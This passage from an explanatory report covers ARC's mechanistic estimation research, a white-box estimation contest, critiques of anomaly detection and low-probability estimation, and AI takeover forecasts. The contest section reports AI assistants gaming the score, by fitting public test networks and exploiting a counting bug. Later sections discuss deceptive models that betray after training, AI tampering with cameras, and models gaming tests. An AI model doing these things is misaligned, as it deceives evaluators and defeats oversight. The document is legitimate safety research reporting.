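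ARC measured full understanding by surprise accounting, a stricter standard than is usual in interpretability, where researchers often describe the main mechanism and leave some of the behaviour unexplained. ARC released the models partly to argue that researchers who hope for complete explanations had spent too much effort on "partially understanding incredibly complex models" and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It acknowledged some earlier attempts at full understanding, such as work on networks that perform modular addition, but did not think the field was close to explaining its own models.

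GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as a 432-parameter network, so the failure to explain the small network is strong evidence that people cannot produce complete explanations of large models by hand. ARC plans to have an algorithm build the explanations instead. The failure is more troubling for the design of that algorithm, because researchers usually learn how to automate a task by first doing it themselves, and ARC has few worked examples of learned structure to draw on.

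Small networks may also be unusually hard for their size. ARC's theorem depends on many small effects averaging out, as they do in a wide random network. A narrow network has fewer neurons to average over, and matching sampling at high precision on narrow random networks is still an open problem. The result on 432 parameters therefore does not imply that difficulty grows in proportion to size, but it does mean that no complete explanation of even a modest trained network yet supports ARC's approach.

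### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC tried to speed up progress on the base case with a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited algorithms that estimate the average output of random ReLU networks from their weights. Contestants submitted code that could use any method, including sampling, and the organisers ran it on randomly drawn networks. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, wrote that the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but that the leaderboard would show whether they were right.

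Only the estimates for the last layer counted. In Phase 1 the score for each network was

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the computation used and B is the budget. Lower scores are better. A method that used half its budget had its error halved, and the discount stopped at a tenth. For plain sampling the discount makes no difference, because running half as many samples doubles the expected error. A contestant could therefore improve on sampling only by getting more accuracy from each operation or by doing the same calculation with fewer operations.

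The organisers made the networks deeper for Phase 1 and then wider for Phase 2. AIcrowd announced these changes in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOPs per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
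| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Each round's budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The leading warm-up entries appeared to combine ARC's third-order cumulant method with small trained networks that took the method's estimates as input. In Phase 1, methods based on sampling took the lead.

### How the leading entries worked

The fullest account of Phase 1 is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey that a contestant wrote with AI help. It compares the methods that contestants published, which cover some of the public results after the organisers' last rescoring.

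| Entry | Method | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ednacob | Unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Team Puffi, main entry | Fixed set of inputs, with a correction from cumulants | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| kaileh57 | Fixed set of inputs | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Improved cumulant propagation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

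Several teams independently chose the same fixed set of 66,048 inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) explains that these points lie on a sphere in 256 dimensions, arranged so that averaging any polynomial of degree 5 or less over them gives its exact average over the sphere. A ReLU network is not such a polynomial, but the evenly spread points still represent the sphere better than random ones. The entry averaged each network's outputs over all 66,048 points, and its error was about 2.7 times lower than that of plain sampling.

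A faster way to multiply matrices then cut the method's computation from 99 to 64 per cent of the budget. In tests on one set of networks, this improved the score by a factor of 1.54, but it did not change the error or make the networks' behaviour any clearer.

This method is not mechanistic under ARC's informal rule, because it assumes that the network behaves on other inputs as it does on the 66,048 tested, and it chooses those inputs without using the weights. It also uses no randomness while it runs, so "avoids random sampling" would be a poor definition of "mechanistic". Christiano and colleagues warned in 2022 about estimators that rely on a fixed list of inputs.

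Mechanistic analysis did help as a supplement. Team Puffi's main entry used cumulants from the first few layers to correct the average from the fixed inputs, which lowered the error by about 18 per cent. The team's second entry was closer to what ARC wanted. It replaced the most computationally demanding part of cumulant propagation with a compressed approximation. Its error was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times that of the fixed-input average.

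Nobody outside the contest's organisers seems to know how the first-placed entry worked. In the survey, jamesrahenry says it used an amount of compute typical of methods with a fixed set of inputs. But kaileh57 had proved, using the theory of infinitely wide networks, that no fixed set of that size with positive weights could do noticeably better than the 66,048 points. The winning entry's error was about five times lower, so if it was legitimate, it probably adapted to each network. Its score alone isn't enough to tell whether it used real structural insight.

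### AI assistants and the scoring system

The organisers encouraged contestants to use AI, partly to see how far AI systems could get by improving a well-defined score. AI systems wrote much of the code. The entrant skye_nygaard called the code "substantially model-written", and another contestant listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. The survey suggests that so many teams may have chosen similar methods partly because they relied on similar AI models.

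The assistants sometimes improved the score in the wrong way. One contestant asked a second AI model to check GPT-5.5's work, learned that GPT-5.5 had fitted an estimator to the public test networks, and added safeguards against this. Another found that the operation counter counted only about half the operations in certain calculations, told the organisers, and did not put forward the entry that used the bug. In the contest forum post *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) asked about an entry whose computation varied among the public networks but was identical on all the private ones. At the end of Phase 1, the organisers removed the two best scores, one of which was more than a hundred times lower than the score that then moved into first place. They did not publish a technical explanation. In Phase 2, they required all calculations to go through the operation counter.

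Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. A contestant's forum post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners, but no final results appear to have been published by 5 December.

### What a number can select for

After Phase 1, AIcrowd acknowledged that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". It said the organisers had made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that mechanistic methods like cumulant propagation could compete. The change made sense for a contest meant to produce ideas about mechanistic estimation, but it made Phase 2 a weaker test of whether mechanistic methods are generally better.

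A comparison by jamesrahenry in the survey suggests why the shape mattered. It tested a simple analytic method against sampling, allowing 2n samples for a network of width n. Sampling overtook the analytic method before 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. On Phase 1's networks, with 512 samples, the two were about equal. The contest's budget was more than a hundred times larger than that, which favours sampling further, because sampling's error keeps falling with more computation while a cumulant method of fixed order stops improving.

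These results are evidence against ARC's current algorithms on deep networks, where Wu and colleagues had already reported a weakness. They are much weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good mechanistic estimator exists. ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithm could also still be correct even though nobody found that algorithm in the contest, but this makes the expectation difficult to test.

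The organisers judge entries on more than their score. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves ARC's understanding. ARC chooses these winners at its own discretion, although a numerical target was supposed to make such judgement unnecessary. ARC prefers mechanistic ideas and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants or AI-written code that nobody can decipher.

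ARC had hoped to avoid that judgement with a stricter target. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, enough to make the sum finite. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum without anyone having to define "mechanistic". *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas.

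Just as ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample makes the general conjecture very likely false but does not refute the matching sampling principle. Separately, the target was flawed because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have a finite sum too, so a search for low errors could have returned the kind of method that did well in Phase 1. The work had taken about a person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake, mainly because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC still sometimes gives AI systems this target as a rough guide but no longer prioritizes the research.

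## Objections from a former researcher and ARC's revised claims, 2025 to 2026

ARC's successful estimators work on networks with random weights and on inputs whose distribution ARC can write down exactly. A chatbot has learned from text that people wrote, and much of what it does depends on facts about the world. David Matolcsi, a theorist at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thought this difference was the most likely reason for ARC's plan to fail. In 2025, after leaving ARC and joining the European AI Office, he published three posts on the obstacles he saw to the search for explanations and to its two intended uses, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) and low probability estimation (LPE). He wrote them with ARC's support, and ARC recommended them on its website to readers who wanted to understand objections to its plans.

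### Why ARC had published so little

Matolcsi took part of the blame for ARC's silence. Soon after joining, he noticed that nobody had written down many of the questions ARC was working on, and he volunteered to do it. He kept putting it off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. He finally wrote the posts because his memory of the plan would only get worse after he left. He warned that the posts probably still misrepresented some of what Christiano and Xu believed.

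He is generous to ARC in his account. If a full-time researcher could not reconstruct the plan after fifteen months of talking to its inventors, outsiders had little chance of finding its flaws.

Matolcsi gave the full plan about a zero chance of success and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10 to 20 per cent. He explained that with so much at stake, any higher figure would have obliged him to return to ARC. That is a motive for choosing the number, not evidence for it, so his arguments deserve more weight than his estimate. Most of them are about how little ARC had built, not about whether the plan was impossible. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool (studying tiny networks) and another paving the road in New York (discussing how to use explanations that nobody could yet describe).

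### A conjecture with no simple argument

Matolcsi also doubted the no-coincidence principle. ARC's researchers had tested it on famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a heuristic explanation that seemed about as simple as the statement. The most worrying exception was Hadamard's conjecture that, for every n divisible by 4, one can fill an n × n grid with +1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

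A naive use of the presumption of independence even points the other way. In a random 100 × 100 grid, two given rows match in exactly half their places with a probability of about 0.08. If all 4,950 pairs of rows were independent, the expected number of suitable grids would be

2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ × 0.0796⁴'⁹⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻²'⁴³⁰

Mathematicians can build such grids in certain sizes, and their constructions explain why those grids exist, but not why there should be one for every multiple of 4. Matolcsi wrote that ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. He thought this was an awkward foundation for work on alignment.

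In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still considered the general principle very likely true. He pointed out that people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computational experiment, such as a search algorithm that works 99 per cent of the time when one expected 1 per cent. This record is encouraging, but it consists mostly of phenomena simple enough to notice and study by hand.

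### "Obama" after "Barack"

Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities. The language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. The model's weights don't explain why he became president, so an explanation of the model has to take that fact as given. But a developer could also treat a model's consistent good behavior on tests as a regularity in the data, and a deceptive model would then pass without further examination. ARC therefore had to decide which regularities an explanation could take as given, and Matolcsi thought it kept postponing the question because it had made no progress on it.

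Hilton replied in 2025 that this objection was among those that worried him most. He suggested that ARC could first aim for a theory of heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks, which would probably be useful for something even if the larger plan changed. Matolcsi asked for a use that did not involve empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application could avoid them, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

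They found one possible exception, which was estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe occurs on formally defined inputs. A second network could produce these inputs by turning random numbers into realistic prompts. But developers would have to train that network on real text, so the same problem would arise for that network. Hilton still wanted to work out what an explanation is first, though he now thought it was worth working on both problems partly in parallel.

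Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. He recalled that ARC had once expected to take even some logical facts as given regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. This had been alarming because one could then take a model's honesty as given too. ARC's new position is that it must explain everything in a purely computational system, and may leave something unexplained only when data comes from an unknown source. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing out games.

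For real data, Christiano proposed looking for the simplest facts from which a model's performance follows. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. But the claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning method that prefers simple hypotheses would not adopt it as a basic fact about the data.

This largely answers the objection for chess programs and other closed systems. ARC can no longer excuse a failure there by calling the behaviour it can't explain a regularity, and it can test itself without real data. For language models, the answer is still a proposal. Christiano acknowledged that separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes would take real work, and ARC had not begun to test this separation. It may be especially hard when the training data include the model's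 own earlier outputs, because facts about the data are then partly facts about the model.

### What to spend an explanation on

In 2025 ARC planned to limit the search for explanations to a fixed share of the computation used to train the model. A loss function would reward explanations of whatever mattered most. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to write such a function. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. But a search rewarded for this might exhaust its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it reached any sign of deception.

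One commenter answered that ordinary training already makes this kind of choice. Models trained by gradient descent memorise Obama's name but compress facts about falling fruit into a rule, without anyone specifying which to do. The commenter suggested that a good loss function for explanations might strike the same balance. Matolcsi replied that training rewards a model only for predicting well, whereas the search for explanations would also have to uncover scheming that contributes nothing to the predictions, while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to them.

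By 2026 Christiano believed that ARC no longer needed to make this choice for computations. He imagined a family of estimators, G_m(X|π), where m is the computing budget, instead of a single estimator G(X|π). The explanation π records all the structure that training put into the model, so for a model with a trillion parameters it should need roughly a trillion parameters. It has to help with typical questions about the model, not one question chosen in advance. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. π leaves out unimportant details that have no structure, and G_m works out more of them as m grows.

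With this change, ARC no longer needs to rank a model's behaviours by importance, but it needs a complete explanation instead of a selective one. Christiano conceded that this made the plan look much more ambitious and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC must also still choose which facts about the outside world to learn. He would have it learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, on the theory that this covers everything the model itself could have learned.

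Neither version addresses a practical problem Matolcsi raised. ARC wants to build the explanation while the model trains, starting with pretraining. But a company might keep adapting a base model it trained years earlier, when nobody was recording how its structure formed. Matolcsi thought ARC might have to ask the company to start from scratch.

### Explanations that rely on someone's goals

People often explain events by what somebody wants. A shopper expects to find food on the shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, without knowing where the shop buys its food. Matolcsi expected that any short explanation of events in a world full of agents would need to appeal to what agents want in this way. In the SmartVault, however, such an explanation could hide whether the AI is guarding the diamond or faking the picture, which is what the owner wants to know.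 "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is good at its job" explains the video equally well in both cases.

ARC could forbid this kind of step inside the AI it is studying, but the AI might build a second AI, hire people, search the web or run code. ARC usually answered that an explanation need only include what the model knows about such things. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens, rather than what the model believes will happen.

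Christiano's 2026 reply clarifies part of this. ARC does want to explain the model's actual success, and its explanation will include learned facts about the surroundings, such as that a calculator returns correct results. Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that if a model builds another AI, both people and the model will be unsure whether the new one is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to AI systems that do AI research, as it would to human researchers, but it does not promise that an aligned AI will build only aligned successors, so the vault's owner is still exposed if the original AI delegates the theft to another AI.

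### False alarms and half-finished tampering

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), deals with harmless new events. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robots carrying the diamond, which drops back into place. The cameras show the diamond because it is there, but nothing like this happened in training. It is hard to see how a detector could accept this case and still flag a fake diamond.

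His colleagues agreed that some false alarms of this kind would happen. He expected them constantly, for instance whenever a robber brought a different type of drill, while others thought only something stranger would trigger them. He doubted that the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

ARC often avoided the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming a trusted model T that is too slow for everyday use. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers, and an anomaly is any case in which U's answer would differ from T's. The detector must run about as fast as U, so it can't run T. As Matolcsi understood it, the detector would look for parts of U that correspond to parts of T. He thought this was hopeless when T is a program that finds the best chess move by examining every possible continuation and U is a neural network that plays well by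 other means.

Christiano later wrote, in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, that an explanation of a chess program should make it possible to estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position against a given opponent, and that this estimate should fall if the program decides to play badly. This avoids matching U with T piece by piece, because the question is about winning rather than agreement with a perfect player. But he expected a chess program to be just as hard to explain as a language model.

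For the general problem, ARC proposed a method that relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose someone deletes half the actions of an AI guarding a diamond. If the AI was guarding it honestly, a thief may get in, but all the cameras will show the same empty pedestal. If the AI had planned to tamper with two cameras, one may show a diamond and the other none. The predictor could therefore forecast the results of many subsets of the planned actions, and any forecast in which the cameras disagree would reveal tampering.

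Matolcsi called this clever but doubted it would be enough. Forty actions have about a trillion subsets, though he thought an efficient search might cope with that. An AI that hires people to do the tampering may leave no inconsistent halfway stage, because it either hires them or doesn't. ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, but it is unclear what should happen when the deleted part is a fact such as the constancy of gravity.

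The proposal can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, deleting half the defence makes the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. It was also unclear to Matolcsi why any of this needed heuristic explanations. Researchers can already delete parts of a model's input or add noise to its activations and look for inconsistencies, and he supported such experiments.

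Matolcsi also doubted whether mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) would work on deceptive models. A model that behaves well in training and later betrays its owners could be said to act for the same reason throughout, to gain power. A detector that defines "the usual reason" broadly would miss the betrayal, while one that defines it narrowly would flag harmless new behavior. Hilton listed false alarms among the objections that troubled him most. Christiano's 2026 reply to Matolcsi did not address them, and ARC has put MAD aside for now.

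### Probabilities lost in the noise

In the third post, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi considers a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, all of them occur together with a probability of

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²

If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The answer depends on how people write, which may not be clear from the model's weights.

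ARC replied that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi accepted this as a reasonable standard but thought it made the estimates much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since a model seldom knows how often something will trigger it. He also tried for a year to understand what ARC meant by the model's knowledge, or by what gradient descent "knows", and admitted that he still could not explain it. If it meant the probability that a scheming model consciously assigns to getting a chance to strike, then extracting that number was the same problem as ELK.

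Matolcsi also argued that the estimates could fail as a training signal, even if nobody took them literally. He used an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model can easily check the factors once someone finds them, but an artificial prompt containing a random prime of the right length would include a correct factor only about once in 10³⁰⁵ attempts. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would be so small that training against it would hardly affect the model's plan to misbehave.

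Hilton also named this as one of his main worries, and ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method. Christiano later allowed for extra advice, but this does not obviously help. A prime factor of RSA-2048 is only about 1,024 bits long, so suitable advice exists, but nobody could supply it before solving the challenge.

Matolcsi's simplest test was to estimate how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible, because a story can reach that ending in so many ways. Under Christiano's 2026 position, ARC undertakes to explain this kind of behaviour, because the prompts come from an exactly defined distribution and, without web searches, the rest is pure computation.

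### What ARC still needs

The Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View*, describes how much had changed since Matolcsi wrote. Winer lists what the plan requires and is frank about how far each part had progressed.

| Ingredient | Purpose | Winer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Estimate a network's behaviour from its weights | Often far better than sampling, with new lessons from every architecture |
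| Tools for finding structure | Turn what training adds to a network into advice for the estimator | Half-baked, with no non-trivial case fully understood |
| Methods for real data | Handle inputs known only through examples | Very little concrete thought so far |
| Something to align to | Score a model's outputs with a mathematical function, however slow | The most neglected part |
| MAD (optional) | Check that outputs look good for the right reasons | On the back burner |

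The row on real data restates Matolcsi's main objection. Winer thought that within a few months this had gone from a problem ARC did not know how to approach to a series of definite technical questions ARC had not yet got to. In his simplest example, the data follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. ARC would use samples to estimate that average and calculate everything else from the network.

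Suppose a network's inputs follow a bell curve with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 samples, estimating how often the network outputs 1 by counting the 1s typically gives an error of 27 per cent. Estimating the average of the inputs and calculating the frequency from it gives an error of about 3 per cent. This improvement relies on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of what people type into a chatbot.

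Matolcsi's posts had hardly mentioned the ingredient Winer considered most neglected. Winer favoured an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgement, similar to the hope described in the 2021 report. The difficulty is rewarding an AI for improving the world without also rewarding it for persuading the user that the world has improved. Winer suspected that ARC's tools, if they worked at all, could train a model to do this, but he did not expect to be able to test this for years.

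### The August 2026 forecasts

In announcing his return as executive director, Christiano made ARC's most specific public forecasts since 2021. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup if that happened.

He described the plan as two bets. He was confident in the bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gave less than even odds to the riskier bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If that bet holds, a search similar to gradient descent can explain any behaviour that gradient descent can produce.

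Christiano estimated that ARC had about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about these models that can't be answered by sampling. Counting smaller benefits as well, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. His 10 per cent estimate is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi remembered, so Christiano's greater clarity about the plan had not made him more optimistic than his colleagues used to be.

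He also wrote that if the bet fails, there is "a significant probability" of finding out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). This improves on forecasts without a deadline, but he didn't say how high that probability is or what result would count as failure. He came closer to giving a criterion in his replies to readers, where he said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone, and that ARC was prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does.

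### Readers' criticism

One reader objected that current alignment techniques are mostly adjustments to ordinary reinforcement learning. The reader did not rule out that such adjustments could align a superhuman system, but thought the case for it very weak. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He added that existing methods might be good enough in principle, but people might still lose control by applying them badly. He considered this one of the main arguments against working at ARC, since someone who finds it likely could do more good by improving the methods companies already use.

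Another reader argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the situation, so no account of the weights could reveal it. The same action may be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another. A third reader asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanations too, and Christiano replied that a mechanistic loss could penalise how a model thinks, whereas a model can make its behaviour look right on any training example.

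He then described a sequence in which ARC first explains computations, whose meaning is exact, as it is doing now, and later moves to observable events that are still easy to define. The hard part is referring to something hidden, such as the real diamond, as the cause of what the cameras show. He had ideas about this but called them "far from a complete story". The reply about gaming is reasonable if ARC's explanations are complete, but it depends on the riskier of his two bets succeeding. The objection about meaning still stands, and it is close to the problem ARC started with in 2021.

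One reader called the plan a bet on P = NP and expected it to fail. Christiano agreed that it might well fail but said this had little to do with P = NP. Others asked whether the plan would work for models that keep learning after release or for many AI systems acting together, and whether good explanations would also help companies build more capable AI. ARC appears not to have replied to these questions.

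One contestant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge said in the comments that a private tool had already explained AlgZoo's 432-parameter network. The posted summary, written by an AI model, gives an accuracy of 0.953019 and exactly the same figure from random sampling. Two independent methods would need more than a hundred billion samples to agree reliably to six decimal places, so the tool had probably classified the errors in the same sample. That could be useful, but ARC wants an estimate derived from the network's structure instead, and outsiders can't check the contestant's claim while the code is private.

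### Less time than the plan assumes

Christiano soon came to see the timeline as more urgent. In September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was now a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. He thought that AI might completely take over AI research within several months, or only after several years.

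On 16 November, speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. According to the episode's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling it, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution along the way. In August he had argued against relying only on such help, because people might be too busy with emergencies to check and use what the AI systems found.

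If development is that fast, ARC could lose its chance before Winer's neglected ingredients are ready to test, perhaps only a few months after Christiano expects to learn whether the main bet is failing. He appears to have published no revision of the 10 per cent figure by 5 December 2026. In November, the newest post on ARC's blog was still Winer's overview from June.
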